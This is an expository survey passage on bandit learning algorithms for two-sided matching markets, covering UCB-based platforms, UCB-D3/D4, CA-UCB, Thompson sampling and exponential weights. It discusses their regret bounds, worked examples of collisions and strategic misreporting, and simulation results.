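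In the next round p3 still has no new sample of a1. Its margin for a1 widens slightly as t grows, while its margin for a3 shrinks because it gets a3 every time. So p3 keeps ranking a1 first, and the platform keeps producing the same matching. The other two players lose in every round, while p3 loses nothing. Because the matching is stable, their regret against the player-pessimal matching is zero and the UCB guarantee holds. Later authors read the example as a conflict between stability and fairness.

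The lock is imperfect because p1 and p2 also use UCB. When either of them tries a3, p3 can get a1 for that round, but these trials become rarer over time. If p1 and p2 have gaps of 1 between successive arms, together they make about 3 log t such trials by round t. The UCB formula then gives p3 a margin of roughly 0.7 on a1, which is far too wide for p3 to detect its mistake if its own gap between a3 and a1 is 0.05.

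Liu, Mania and Jordan simulated the market with these gaps, averaging 100 runs. The regret of p1 and p2 against the player-optimal matching grew linearly with the number of rounds.

The rotating platform would avoid the trap because it makes p3 sample a1. For 100,000 rounds and a gap of 0.05, its formula requires about 8,400 samples of each arm, or about 25,000 rounds of rotation. Player p1 loses an average of 1 per round during the rotation, or about 25,000 in total. Under UCB, p1 loses 100,000 if the error persists from the start. Players p1 and p2 therefore need p3 to explore, even though p3 gets its best arm either way.

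### Players who gain from others' learning

Some players do better while others are learning than they would in a stable matching. Liu, Mania and Jordan simulated 20 players and 20 arms under the UCB platform. All players ranked the arms alike, all arms ranked the players alike, and successive arms differed by 0.1. The only stable matching gives the top player the best arm and the 20th player the worst. Averaged over 50 runs, the top player's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and the 20th player's regret was negative.

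That player's stable partner is the worst arm in the market, so any change is an improvement. Whenever a higher-ranked player tries a poor arm, a lower-ranked player gets a better one. In this market, the platform assigns every arm in every round and each arm is worth the same to every player, so exploration only moves reward between players, and the regrets of all 20 add up to zero.

A rotation shifts even more reward between players. While it lasts, the 20th player gains 0.95 per round by getting an average arm instead of the worst one, and the top player loses 0.95. Instability also benefited the lowest-ranked woman in the simulated dating market.

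### Misreporting to the platform

Classical results show that in a single run of Gale-Shapley with known preferences, no player on the proposing side can get a better partner by submitting a false ranking if everyone else is honest. This also holds on the rotating platform, where players have no influence on who explores what and submit a ranking that counts only once.

The UCB platform uses the players' rankings in every round, so a player could lie in some rounds to profit from the others' mistakes or to change what the others learn. Liu, Mania and Jordan prove a limit on the gain when everyone else submits honest UCB rankings. A player can get an arm better than its player-optimal partner only when some other player ranks arms wrongly, and under UCB this happens in only on the order of log T rounds. So lying can gain the player at most order log T in total over matching with its player-optimal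 partner in every round.

If the market has only one stable matching, a player therefore gains almost nothing by lying. If there are several, a player matched with its worst stable partner might still get a better one by lying. Liu, Mania and Jordan left this question open, but their own three-player market is an example where lying works.

Suppose p1 always tells the platform that it likes a3 second and a2 least. When p3 wrongly proposes to a1 and a1 rejects p1, p1 goes to a3 instead of a2. Player p2 therefore keeps a2, and p3 keeps a1 and finally samples it. With a gap of 0.05, p3 needs about 6 log T / 0.05² such samples, or about 33,000 over a million rounds. In nearly all the other rounds, p3 ranks a3 first and p1 gets a1.

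Compared with honest reporting in the locked market, p1 loses 1 in each of those 33,000 rounds and gains 1 in almost all the rest, for a net gain of more than 900,000. Player p2 also gains, while p3 loses about 1,700, the ordinary loss from learning that it had previously avoided. So players on the UCB platform have good reason to be honest in markets with one stable matching, but not in every market.

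The model takes the arms' rankings as known, but freelancers on a real platform have incentives too and could misstate theirs. *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* (2024) cites a 1982 theorem by the economist Alvin Roth that no method that always produces a stable matching can make honesty the best policy for both sides. *Improved Bandits in Many-to-one Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (2024) has a stronger result for the players alone. In its algorithm, each player reports either its favourite available arm or that it is still unsure. Naming the wrong arm leads to a worse partner, and pretending to be unsure delays the player's entry without changing its final match.

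### The first scheme without a platform

Liu, Mania and Jordan also proposed a three-stage version of explore-then-commit for players who cannot communicate and see only their own rewards and the collisions they lose.

1. The players explore for HK rounds. At the start of every block of K rounds, each player draws a random order of the arms and approaches them in that order. It updates its average for an arm only when it gets the arm.
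2. For N rounds, the players run Gale-Shapley by proposing at the same time. Each approaches the arm with the highest average among those where it has not yet lost a collision in this stage.
3. Each player stays with the last arm it obtained in the proposal stage.

The proposal stage is too short as described. In the three-player market with p3's error, the proposals take four steps, one more than N. After three steps, p3 has just lost a1 to p2 and has not yet approached a3. It would therefore return to a1, its last successful arm, collide with p2 and earn nothing for the rest of the game. Kong and Li prove that N² steps are always enough, and over a long horizon the extra rounds reduce total reward only slightly.

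Most of the loss comes from exploration. The rotating platform sends each player to a different arm in every round, so every attempt succeeds. When players instead choose the order in which they try the arms independently and at random, many attempts fail because the arm accepts a competing player it prefers. In a market with ten players and ten arms, a player whom every arm ranks last succeeds only 39% of the time. Exploration has to last long enough for that player to learn its preferences, because its errors can make other players lose their partners.

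The proof also allows for an unlucky player who gets only half the expected samples. To guarantee as many samples as the platform provides, H must therefore be about 2/0.39, or 5.2, times as large as h. In the earlier example with a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, exploration grows from 40,500 rounds to about 209,000, a fifth of the game.

A player can also lose more in each of those rounds. Under the platform, an exploring player loses only the difference in value between its stable partner and the arm it is trying. The bound for the decentralised scheme counts the stable partner's whole value as lost in every round of exploration, as if the player earned nothing. This overstates the loss, though in the ten-by-ten market most of the least favoured player's attempts do earn nothing.

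Choosing H still requires knowing T and Δ, and Liu, Mania and Jordan presented the scheme mainly to motivate a search for better ones. Liu, Ruan and colleagues wrote that Liu, Mania and Jordan's paper had left open the problem of finding a viable decentralised algorithm. Kong and Li later achieved a bound of the same order as the rotating platform's, without a platform or advance knowledge of Δ.

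## Markets where all partners rank the players alike, from 2020

*Dominate or Delete* (Sankararaman, Basu and Sankararaman, 2020) gives the first method that needs neither a platform nor advance knowledge of T or Δ. It works only when every arm ranks the players in the same order, as freelancers might if they all went by one public rating of employers. Economists call this serial dictatorship. The top player takes the arm it likes best, the next takes its favorite of those left, and so on down the ranking. The result is the only stable matching.

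The top player, p1, never loses a collision, so it faces an ordinary bandit problem and can run UCB as if it were alone. Every other player has to find the best arm that the players ranked above it leave free, while those players are still learning which arms they prefer.

A player could run UCB and count each lost collision as a reward of zero, and so gradually give up on arms that higher-ranked players hold. Sankararaman and colleagues show that this can be slow. Suppose p1 has settled on a1, and p2's only other arm is worth a small amount ε. p2 now gets zero from a1, but needs many rounds to distinguish that from ε. Its regret is of order log T / ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

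### How UCB-D3 works

In UCB-D3, the players first find out their ranks. They all approach a1 in the first round, and the winner has rank 1 and stays there. The rest move on to a2, where the winner has rank 2, and so on for N − 1 rounds.

The rest of the game consists of phases, each with twice as many learning rounds as the one before. In these rounds each player runs UCB on its current list of arms and ignores the collisions it loses. It then guesses that its stable partner is the arm it obtained most often in that phase.

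The players announce these guesses by colliding on purpose, much as in SIC-MMAB. Each player except p1 takes a turn approaching all K arms one by one, while every other player stays on the arm they obtained most often. Suppose p1 is on a2 and p2 is on a4 when p3 takes its turn. p3 loses at a2 and a4 and wins everywhere else, including at arms where lower-ranked players are waiting. It therefore leaves a2 and a4 off its list for the next phase.

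Each deletion lasts for only one phase, because a superior may have announced the wrong arm. If p1 has an unlucky run and announces a3, p2 avoids a3 for the next phase, and p2's own choice may then mislead p3. These errors stop in order of rank. Player p1 learns undisturbed, so from some phase onwards it always announces its best arm. After that p2 always deletes the right arm, so p2 eventually settles too, and then p3 does.

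With ten players and ten arms, the announcements take 90 rounds per phase. That is more than the 64 learning rounds of the seventh phase, but over a million rounds the announcements take only about 1,700.

A player has little to gain by deviating from the method while the others follow it. Its actions don't affect the players ranked above it, so it can get a better arm than its stable partner only in rounds when one of those players leaves such an arm free. Under UCB-D3 there are only on the order of log T such rounds.

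In simulations with up to 10 players and 15 arms, UCB-D3 had lower regret than Liu, Mania and Jordan's three-stage scheme and came close to their UCB platform. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this performance. For 20 players, 20 arms and a gap of 0.05, the bound on how long the players take to settle is more than 500 million rounds per rank. In a simulated market with five players and five arms, the players settled within 13 phases, or about 8,500 rounds.

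### What a low rank costs

Sankararaman and colleagues also proved that some regret is unavoidable. In the worst markets, the regret of the player ranked j is at least of order

max( (j − 1) log T / Δ², K log T / Δ )

The part with Δ² comes from the superiors' learning. Suppose that p1's stable partner is worth 0.50 to p1, and player j's stable partner is worth 0.45 to p1. In a second market, identical except that player j's partner is worth 0.51 to p1, p1 should take that partner instead. p1 can tell which market it is in only from its own rounds with player j's partner. An error that p1 never corrects causes a loss proportional to T, so a method that does well in both markets must keep the chance of error to about 1/T. With a gap of Δ, this takes on the order of log T / Δ² rounds.

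Player j cannot have the arm in any of those rounds. Each of the other higher-ranked players has to try the arm about as often, and they cannot share rounds because an arm serves only one player at a time. Player j therefore loses the arm for as many rounds as all their trials combined. In the market Sankararaman and colleagues use for the proof, player j's stable partner is worth 0.5 to it and every other arm 0.25. Each lost round adds at least 0.25 to player j's regret, even if it knows exactly when to step aside. Over a long game, the regret is at least (j − 1) log T / (16Δ²).

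The other part, K log T / Δ, is the ordinary bandit cost of player j's own learning about up to K arms.

For 20 arms, a gap of 0.05 and a million rounds, the two parts are as follows, with constant factors left out.

| Rank | Superiors' learning | Own learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 22,100 | 5,500 |
| 20 | 105,000 | 5,500 |

At rank 2 the two parts of the loss are equal, and from rank 3 down the superiors' learning adds more. The table shows how the loss grows with rank, not its actual size. With the factor of 1/16, the minimum loss at rank 20 is about 6,600. No algorithm can prevent low-ranked players from losing more in markets like the one in the proof.

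Boursier and Perchet report that radio devices can do better by using their collisions, matching a central planner whose regret grows only with 1/Δ. Sankararaman and colleagues attribute the difference to the collision rule. When everyone in a collision loses, everyone notices and can move apart, but in a matching market the higher-ranked player never finds out that it has displaced someone.

This can explain only part of the problem, because a platform that prevents every collision also faces it. Xu and colleagues show that such a platform must try each player about 2 log T / Δ² times with every worse arm that no higher-ranked player needs. The bigger reason is that arms p1 can barely tell apart may differ greatly in value to the player it displaces, as in Liu, Mania and Jordan's two-player market. In the basic radio model, a device forced to move to a nearly equal channel loses little,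 because all devices value the channels alike.

### Closing the gap between the bounds

The main part of UCB-D3's guarantee is of order (j − 1)(K + 1 − j) log T / Δ². For rank 5 in the example, this is about 354,000, or 16 times the 22,100 in the table. The extra factor arises because the proof allows each higher-ranked player log T / Δ² rounds on each arm that player j is still considering, and counts all of those rounds as collisions.

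Wang and Li removed this factor. In their method, a player keeps to one arm for log T rounds at a time and announces any change to lower-ranked players, again through planned collisions, so that they can choose among the remaining arms. A higher-ranked player's exploration can still take the arm that player j needs, but player j can pull another arm in those rounds instead of colliding and getting nothing.

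Their proof also counts the superiors' exploration more carefully, using the fact that worse arms take fewer tries to reject. Suppose a superior's other arms are worse than its stable partner by Δ, 2Δ, 3Δ and so on. The superior needs a quarter as many tries to reject the arm at 2Δ as the one at Δ, and a ninth as many for the arm at 3Δ. For 19 such arms, the total is about 1.6 times the number of tries for the closest arm, instead of 19 times. Kong and Li's method samples all arms equally often, so it doesn't get this saving.

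The resulting bound is of order N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ, which matches the lower bound for the lowest-ranked player. It also improves the guarantee for Liu, Mania and Jordan's UCB platform because, as Wang and Li note, that method behaves in the same way as one version of their algorithm when all arms share a ranking.

The constants still differ widely. Wang and Li's proof allows about 64 log T / Δ² rounds of displacement per superior, while Xu and colleagues' platform needs 2 log T / Δ² trials for each pair. For rank 20 in the example, Wang and Li's bound is several times larger than the game's million rounds. Their players also need to know T, which UCB-D3 does not require.

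Whether the two bounds match also depends partly on how Δ is defined. Sankararaman and colleagues define it as the smallest gap between a player's stable partner and a worse arm that no higher-ranked player needs. Wang and Li define it as the smallest gap between any two arms, so two weak freelancers of nearly equal quality can make their bound very large, even if nobody needs to know which of them is better. If all arms are at least Δ apart, a player's own learning adds only about log K × log T / Δ regret, so the K log T / Δ parts of the two bounds describe different markets. The parts with Δ², which matter more for most players, match.

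### When the arms disagree

Wang and Li's method relies on the common ranking throughout, because each player must know whom it can safely ignore. In practice, freelancers may rank employers differently. A weaker assumption is that someone who knew all the preferences could match the whole market by repeatedly finding a player and an arm that like each other best among those left, then matching and removing them. A market with a common ranking always allows this, starting with p1 and its favourite arm. Any market that allows it has only one stable matching.

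Basu, Sankararaman and Sankararaman (2021) show in *Beyond log^2(T) Regret for Decentralized Bandits in Matching Markets* that UCB-D3 can fail under this weaker assumption, using an example with three players. Player p1 likes a1 best, p2 likes a2 best and p3 likes a3 best. All three arms rank p1 first, but a1 and a2 prefer p2 to p3, while a3 prefers p3 to p2. Suppose p2 has few samples of a3, so its upper confidence bound for a3 is high. If p3 is already at a3, p2 loses there, learns nothing about a3 and keeps trying it. Under a common ranking, p2 would win and learn that a3 is worse than a2. UCB-D3 does not guarantee that p2 will delete a3, and its regret grew in proportion to T in a simulated market that also had a solution by mutually best pairs.

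Their remedy, UCB-D4, adds a second kind of deletion, in which a player who loses too many collisions at an arm drops it for the rest of the phase. The limit is a fraction β of the phase length, with β below 1/K. With three arms and β = 1/6, a player in a phase of 1,024 rounds drops an arm after losing 171 collisions there. Player p2 then leaves a3 and spends most of the phase with a2, which it announces at the end.

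The collision limit must be neither too high nor too low. If β is below 1/K, lost collisions at the other K − 1 arms cannot use up the whole phase, so a player has time to find its stable partner. If the limit grows only with the logarithm of the phase length, a player may drop its stable partner because a few higher-ranked players were trying it out. Once everyone has settled, collisions become too rare to cause more of these deletions.

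UCB-D4 works even in some markets with no mutually best pair. Here is one, with favorites listed first.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p2 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a2 | a3 | a1 |
| Arm a1 | p3 | p1 | p2 |
| Arm a2 | p2 | p1 | p3 |
| Arm a3 | p3 | p1 | p2 |

Every player's favourite arm prefers another player, and the only stable matching is p1 with a1, p2 with a2 and p3 with a3. Player p1 cannot rely on getting a1 while p3 might try it. But p3 can always have a3, which it likes better than a1, so under UCB it soon tries a1 only rarely. Player p1 can then settle on a1 and announce that it has done so. Player p2 deletes a1 and settles on a2, and p3 deletes a1 and a2 and stays with a3. Basu and colleagues' proof follows the same order, showing first which arms become available and then which players settle.

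The exact requirement is that the market has only one stable matching, and still has only one after any set of matched pairs leaves. UCB-D4's regret then grows as NK log T / Δ², plus a fixed amount for settling in. With equal numbers of players and arms, this amount grows at most roughly as N⁴, so doubling the market could multiply it by 16. In simulations with five players and six arms, UCB-D4 did about as well as the UCB platform and better than CA-UCB, whose players watch one another's matches. For markets with several stable matchings, Basu and colleagues proposed a phased explore-then-commit method.

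It is hard to say how many real markets meet the requirement. Pagare, Bandyopadhyay and Juneja (2025) note in *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* that nobody has yet found a condition that identifies exactly the markets with one stable matching. They also cite a result that markets with random preferences and unequal numbers on the two sides usually have only one. That is encouraging, but real preferences are not random, and UCB-D4 also needs the matching to remain unique as pairs leave.

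Pagare and colleagues require only a unique stable matching, but they rely on a central platform. The platform tries pairs until it can identify the stable matching with a chosen level of confidence, using as few trials as possible. They pursue this goal instead of low regret because, they argue, low-regret methods keep switching partners, which is often impractical for employers and freelancers.

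### Learning without announcements

UCB-D3 and UCB-D4, like SIC-MMAB, depend on a common clock and planned collisions. *Decentralized, Communication- and Coordination-free Learning in Structured Matching Markets* (Maheshwari, Mazumdar and Sastry, 2022) uses neither. Its players see only their own outcomes. They don't know the arms' rankings, and after losing a collision they don't learn who won.

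Each player learns an arm's value separately from how easy the arm is to get. It estimates the value by UCB, using only successful rounds. It also keeps a probability of approaching the arm, which tends to rise after successes and fall after lost collisions. In every round, the player goes through its arms from highest to lowest upper confidence bound and decides at random, using each arm's probability, whether to approach it or skip to the next. If it skips them all, it approaches the first.

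The probabilities are based on scores of +1 for a success, −1 for a lost collision and 0 for a skip. If the player would get an arm with probability q, approaching it scores 2q − 1 on average, which is better than skipping when q is more than one half. The player therefore learns to skip an arm that a superior has settled on, however good that arm is, but still tries it occasionally in case it becomes free.

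Maheshwari and colleagues prove that this works if every smaller market made up of some players and at least as many arms contains a mutually best pair. This condition is stricter than UCB-D4's, but it still covers every market with a common ranking. Regret is of order C × NK log T / Δ², where C depends on the market's structure and is larger for players who can settle only after others have.

In the worst case, C grows exponentially with N. If it doubled with every player, it would be about a million for 20 players, and the bound would be useless over any realistic horizon. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this growth to their proof technique rather than the method. In their simulations, regret levelled off quickly, even in markets that did not meet the condition. But these markets had only five players and five arms, which is too few to show how regret grows with N.

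In *Decentralized and Uncoordinated Learning of Stable Matchings*, Etesami and Srikant (2024) proved that players in hierarchical markets can achieve regret of order log T with exponential weights, a standard method that shifts probability towards choices that have done well. They also proved that in general markets, the same method converges quickly once play is close to a stable matching.

Shah, Ferguson and Marden (2024), in *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences*, dropped the assumptions about market structure. Their players don't communicate, yet play converges, in a probabilistic sense, to the player-optimal matching in any market. The guarantee doesn't cover how much the players lose along the way.

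## Avoiding conflicts by watching the other players, from 2020

Most of the methods in the previous section rely on structure in the market, such as a common ranking or a single stable matching. Conflict-avoiding UCB (CA-UCB), which Liu, Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2020, has a regret bound that holds in any market. It needs no platform, no separate phases and no advance knowledge of T or Δ. Each player looks at who got which arm in the last round and avoids arms it would probably fail to get.

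Watching the other players only helps avoid conflicts if players can see all the matches and know which rivals each arm prefers to them. Kong, Yin and Li (2022) defend this assumption in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* by pointing out that workers and colleges usually announce whom they have accepted, though that is more plausible for colleges than for freelancers.

### How CA-UCB works

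Each player follows the same steps.

1. In the first round, every arm has an infinite upper confidence bound, and the player approaches one at random.
2. In every later round, the player first makes a random draw. With probability λ, it approaches the same arm as in the last round, even if it lost there.
3. Otherwise, it rules out every arm that has just served a player whom the arm prefers to it. This leaves the arm it held itself, any idle arms, and any arms that served someone they like less.
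4. Among these, it approaches the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.
5. If it gets the arm, it updates its average and its margin. If it loses, its estimates stay as they were.

Step 3 always leaves at least one arm, because the other N − 1 players can hold at most N − 1 of the K arms.

Suppose there are two players, p1 and p2, and every arm prefers p1. Player p1 effectively runs UCB alone, so it chooses an arm worse than its best in only about log T rounds. Player p2 avoids the arm p1 just held, so the two collide only when p1 switches arms.

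The same reasoning extends to any number of players if all arms share a ranking, and λ can then be zero. If the player ranked k loses a collision or gets an arm worse than its stable partner, that player or a higher-ranked one must have chosen wrongly within the last k rounds. Each error therefore adds to regret for only a short time, and regret grows with log T / Δ², as it does under UCB-D3. In the worst case, though, the bound for CA-UCB grows with the cube of the number of arms, compared with the square for UCB-D3.

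### Players who chase each other in circles

When the arms rank the players differently, setting λ to zero can work very badly. Liu, Ruan and colleagues give an example with two players who both like a1 best. Arm a1 prefers p1 and a2 prefers p2, so the only stable matching pairs p1 with a1 and p2 with a2. If both players start at a1, the game goes as follows.

| Round | Player p1 | Player p2 |
|---|---|---|
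| 1 | gets a1 | loses at a1 |
| 2 | loses at a2 | gets a2 |
| 3 | gets a1 | loses at a1 |
| 4 | loses at a2 | gets a2 |

In round 2, p2 has to go to a2 because a1 accepted p1 in round 1. Player p1 also goes to a2, because it has never been matched with that arm and its bound for it is infinite. It loses, so it gets no sample and the bound stays infinite. In round 3, p1 has to return to a1 because a2 accepted p2 in round 2. Player p2 has never been matched with a1, which was idle in round 2, so it also goes there and loses. This pattern repeats forever. Each player gets its stable partner every other round and nothing in between, so its average regret per round is half the partner's value.

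Random repetition breaks the loop as soon as one player stays put while the other moves. With λ = 0.1, this happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, in each round. The loop therefore lasts less than six rounds on average and has a 2% chance of lasting 20 rounds. If the player who has just won stays, the two immediately reach the stable matching, and each rules out the other's arm. If the player who has just lost stays, each player gets the arm it had never won before, and no infinite bounds remain.

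Repeating a choice does no harm once the market has settled, because the players would stay where they are anyway. Before that, it can waste rounds, since a player who has just lost a collision may make the same choice and lose again. Liu, Ruan and colleagues leave open whether players could use randomness more efficiently.

Loops can form even among players who know their preferences perfectly. Liu, Ruan and colleagues show this with a market of three players.

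| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a3 | a2 | a1 |
| Player p2 | a1 | a3 | a2 |
| Player p3 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| Arm a1 | p3 | p2 | p1 |
| Arm a2 | p1 | p3 | p2 |
| Arm a3 | p2 | p1 | p3 |

Suppose p1 and p3 collide at a2, which takes p1, while p2 has a1 and a3 is idle. In the next round, p1 moves to a3, its favourite, while p3, rejected by a2, moves to a1 and displaces p2. In the third round, p2 moves to a3 and displaces p1, while p3 returns to a2, which p1 had left idle. Player p1 then returns to a2 and displaces p3, while p2 returns to a1, so everyone is back where they started. In every round, two players collide and one arm is idle.

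The cycle continues because two players keep moving at once. If only p1 moves at the start, p3 finds a2 free when it tries again, and every player gets their favourite arm. If only p3 moves, and then only p2, every player gets their second choice. Both outcomes are stable, so whether the players reach their best stable matching or their worst depends on chance. This is why CA-UCB's guarantee applies only to regret measured against the player-pessimal matching.

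### Why the market settles

The general proof uses the same idea of one move at a time. The players' estimates are right in a round if, among the arms each player has not ruled out, the arm with the highest upper confidence bound is the one the player truly likes best. As long as the estimates are right, a stable matching persists. A player would leave its partner only for an arm that it likes better and that has not just served someone the arm prefers to that player. The two would then form a blocking pair, which a stable matching does not have.

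In an unstable market with right estimates, a player in a blocking pair who does not repeat its last choice approaches the best arm with which it forms such a pair. The chance that one particular player does this while all the others repeat is at least

ε = (1 − λ)λ^(N−1)

When this happens, the player gets the arm, which resolves one blocking pair. Abeledo and Rothblum proved in 1995 that from any unstable matching, some sequence of at most N⁴ such steps leads to a stable one. The market therefore becomes stable with probability at least ε^(N⁴) during any N⁴ rounds in which the estimates are correct.

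Random repetition also helps players correct their estimates. Suppose a player overrates an arm and would pick it. With probability at least ε, the player approaches the arm while everyone else repeats, so it gets the arm and a sample. Each sample therefore takes at most 1/ε such rounds on average. The number of rounds in which some player's estimates are wrong is at most of order log T / Δ², times 1/ε, times the number of combinations of players and arms.

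The market may need some time to recover from each error. The proof allows a recovery period long enough that the chance of remaining unstable is negligible over the whole game, and the length of this period grows with log T. Roughly log T / Δ² errors, each followed by a recovery period proportional to log T, give a total of order log² T / Δ². In full, the expected number of rounds in which the players' choices do not form a stable matching is at most

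24 × (N⁵K² / ε^(N⁴+1)) × log T × (log T / Δ² + 3)

and a player's pessimal regret is at most this number times the most it can lose in one round.

### An astronomical constant

The factor involving ε in this bound is enormous. With three players and λ = 0.1, ε is 0.009 and the exponent is 82, so the factor is about 10^168. The bound is below T, the total number of rounds, only when T exceeds 10^170. The best λ for three players is 2/3, which raises ε to 0.148 but still leaves a factor of about 10^68.

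Much of this comes from the method of proof. With two players and λ = 0.1, the factor is about 6 × 10^17, yet the two-player loop breaks after about six rounds. The proof requires all the other players to repeat by chance, but a player who is happy with its arm stays there whatever it draws. In the three-player cycle, p2 would stay at a1 anyway, so the chance that p1 moves alone is 9%, ten times ε. The proof also allows for 81 steps in a row, when one or two would be enough.

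The exponential growth may still be partly real. Liu, Ruan and colleagues cite work from 2008 and 2013 showing that in similar random processes, players who already know their preferences can take exponentially long to reach a stable matching in the worst markets. They suggest looking for faster convergence in narrower classes of markets, or in markets with random preferences.

### Simulations on random markets

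Liu, Ruan and colleagues simulated CA-UCB with λ = 0.1 in markets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 players, with as many arms as players and random preferences. They drew ten markets of each size and ran each one once for 5,000 rounds. Larger markets took longer to settle, but the slowdown was far from exponential. Even for five players, the smallest size they tried, the factor involving ε in the bound is about 10^2533.

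They also varied how similar the players' tastes were in markets with ten players and ten arms. Neither regret nor stability differed noticeably between markets with similar and dissimilar tastes, even though one might expect more collisions when everyone wants the same arms.

These results are good evidence about typical random markets but weak evidence about the worst ones, which random draws may never produce. Even if one market in ten were bad for CA-UCB, a sample of ten would include no bad ones 35% of the time. Real preferences aren't random, and nobody knows whether they are closer to the typical case or the worst one.

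Learning was also easy for the simulated players. The mean rewards of neighbouring arms differed by 1, equal to the standard deviation of a single reward, so the formula 6 log T / Δ² gives about 51 tries to reject a worse arm. With a gap of 0.1, it gives about 5,100, more than the length of the whole simulation. The simulations therefore show more about how well players avoid conflicts than about how well they learn while doing so.

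### Scaring a rival off an arm

Because players react to the previous round's matches, one player can manipulate the others through its own choices. If all arms rank the players in the same order, the manipulator's total gain is at most of order log T, the same bound as under UCB-D3.

In other markets the gain can be much larger. Liu, Ruan and colleagues give this example.

| | First | Second | Third |
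|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a3 | a2 |
| Player p2 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a1 | a3 | a2 |
| Arm a1 | p2 | p1 | p3 |
| Arm a2 | p3 | p2 | p1 |
| Arm a3 | p3 | p1 | p2 |

The only stable matching is p1 with a1, p2 with a2 and p3 with a3. Player p3 prefers a1, but a1 ranks p3 last. If p1 and p2 follow CA-UCB, p3 can get a1 anyway by repeating a three-round feint.

1. Player p3 takes a2, its least favourite arm, which ranks it first. Player p2 loses there.
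2. Player p2 now avoids a2 and goes to a1, its second choice, where it displaces p1. Player p3 moves to a3, which leaves a2 idle.
3. Player p1 avoids a1, because a1 has just served p2. Player p2 returns to a2. Nobody else approaches a1, so p3 gets it.

The feint can fail if p1 or p2 repeats its last choice at the wrong moment, or if p2's estimates are wrong. Liu, Ruan and colleagues prove that at least a fraction 1 − 4λ of attempts succeed (60% when λ = 0.1), apart from a number of failures that grows only with log T.

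Suppose a1 is worth 1 to p3, a3 0.2 and a2 0.1. p3 earns 0.6 in three rounds with its stable partner. With the feint it earns at least 0.1 + 0.19 + 0.6, or about 0.9, so it gains roughly 0.1 per round for as long as the game lasts. Whenever the feint works, p1 gets nothing in two rounds out of three. In the second round p1 loses a1 to p2, and in the third the only arm it has not ruled out is a2, where it loses to p2 again.

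The feint helps p3 only if p3 likes a1 much more than its stable partner. With values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, even a feint that never failed would earn p3 the same as staying with a3. On Liu, Mania and Jordan's UCB platform, however, a player in a market with one stable matching can gain almost nothing by lying, whatever the values. CA-UCB lacks that protection because its players keep away from an arm when they see a rival there.

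### Random draws in place of confidence bounds

Kong, Yin and Li kept CA-UCB's rules for avoiding conflicts but had players judge the arms by Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. Each player keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible values, draws a random value from each distribution, and approaches the arm with the highest draw. At first, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After three rewards of 1 and one of 0, the distribution is narrower and has a mean of 2/3. An arm the player has rarely matched with keeps a wide distribution, so the player sometimes draws a high value for it and approaches it again.

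Players who sampled this way without watching each other would keep colliding. Suppose p1 and p2 both like a1 best, and a1 prefers p1. If p2 has never had a1, its draws for that arm are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its other arm is worth 0.5, p2 approaches a1 about half the time and gets nothing whenever p1 is there, so its regret grows in proportion to T. As in CA-UCB, players prevent most of these collisions by ruling out any arm that has just served a player it prefers to them, and random repetition prevents loops.

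Thompson sampling is harder to analyse in a market than UCB. A good arm's upper confidence bound is almost always at least as high as its true value, so the proof for UCB only has to deal with arms that players overrate, and players correct those estimates by trying the arms. Under Thompson sampling, a few bad rewards can also make a player underrate a good arm. The player then needs more samples of that arm to recover, but rivals may be holding it.

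Kong and colleagues prove a regret bound of the same order as CA-UCB's, log² T / Δ², with the same kind of exponential factor. Their bound also has a term they could not remove, which is proportional to 1/Δ⁶, a factor that equals a million when the gap Δ is 0.1. They also show that if players on Liu, Mania and Jordan's platform use Thompson sampling instead of UCB and report their random draws, their regret can grow in proportion to T.

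The method did better than CA-UCB in experiments by Kong and colleagues, who ran each game 50 times for 100,000 rounds, with arms that were harder to tell apart than in the earlier simulations. In random markets with five players, the worst-off player's regret was lower with Thompson sampling than with CA-UCB at every gap tested between 0.2 and 0.05, and it rose less steeply as the gap shrank.

Other tests used markets with 5 to 40 players and a gap of 0.2. Thompson sampling again beat CA-UCB, but by a smaller margin. At 40 players, Liu, Mania and Jordan's three-stage scheme had slightly lower regret, but some of its runs had not reached a stable matching. These tests cover the learning problem better than the first simulations of CA-UCB, but like those simulations, they provide little evidence about the worst markets.

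Neither method can guarantee low regret against the player-optimal matching. Kong and colleagues point to the three-player market in which p3's mistake keeps p1 and p2 from getting their best arms. Watching the other players doesn't help there, because p3 still gets no samples of the arm it overrates.

### Learning without seeing the others

Other researchers have asked what players can achieve if they see only their own results. Etesami and Srikant treat the market as a game in which each player chooses how likely it is to approach each arm. A player's expected payoff from an arm is the arm's mean reward times the probability that no player the arm prefers also approaches it. The stable matchings are the game's pure Nash equilibria, in which every player settles on a single arm and none could gain by switching on its own.

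In the exponential-weights method, each player keeps a score for every arm. When a player gets an arm, it divides the reward by the probability with which it chose that arm and adds the result to the arm's score. A reward of 0.6 from an arm that the player chooses 10% of the time adds 6, which makes up for how rarely the player tries it. Losing a collision adds nothing. In round t, the player approaches each arm with a probability proportional to exp(score/√t), apart from a little random exploration. The player therefore gradually chooses an arm less often if a rival that the arm prefers usually occupies it, even though the player never sees the rival.

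Etesami and Srikant's regret bound for hierarchical markets, which they describe as logarithmic, also contains a log³ T term that dominates over a long enough horizon. The constant on the log T term grows exponentially with the number of players and is about 2 × 10^13 for five players and a gap of 0.2. Etesami and Srikant believe no analysis of this method could avoid the exponential growth. In general markets, their convergence proof requires the method to start close to a stable matching, but they conjecture that it reaches one from any starting point.

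Another method reaches a stable matching from any start in general markets. Players divide the game into long episodes. In most rounds of an episode, each player approaches its regular arm, but it occasionally tries others. At the end of the episode, it compares the arms' average results, counting lost collisions as zero. If some arm did clearly better than its regular one, the player may switch, but it sometimes stays put on purpose. As in CA-UCB, this inertia gives players a chance to move one at a time, and there is always some sequence of single moves that leads to a stable matching.

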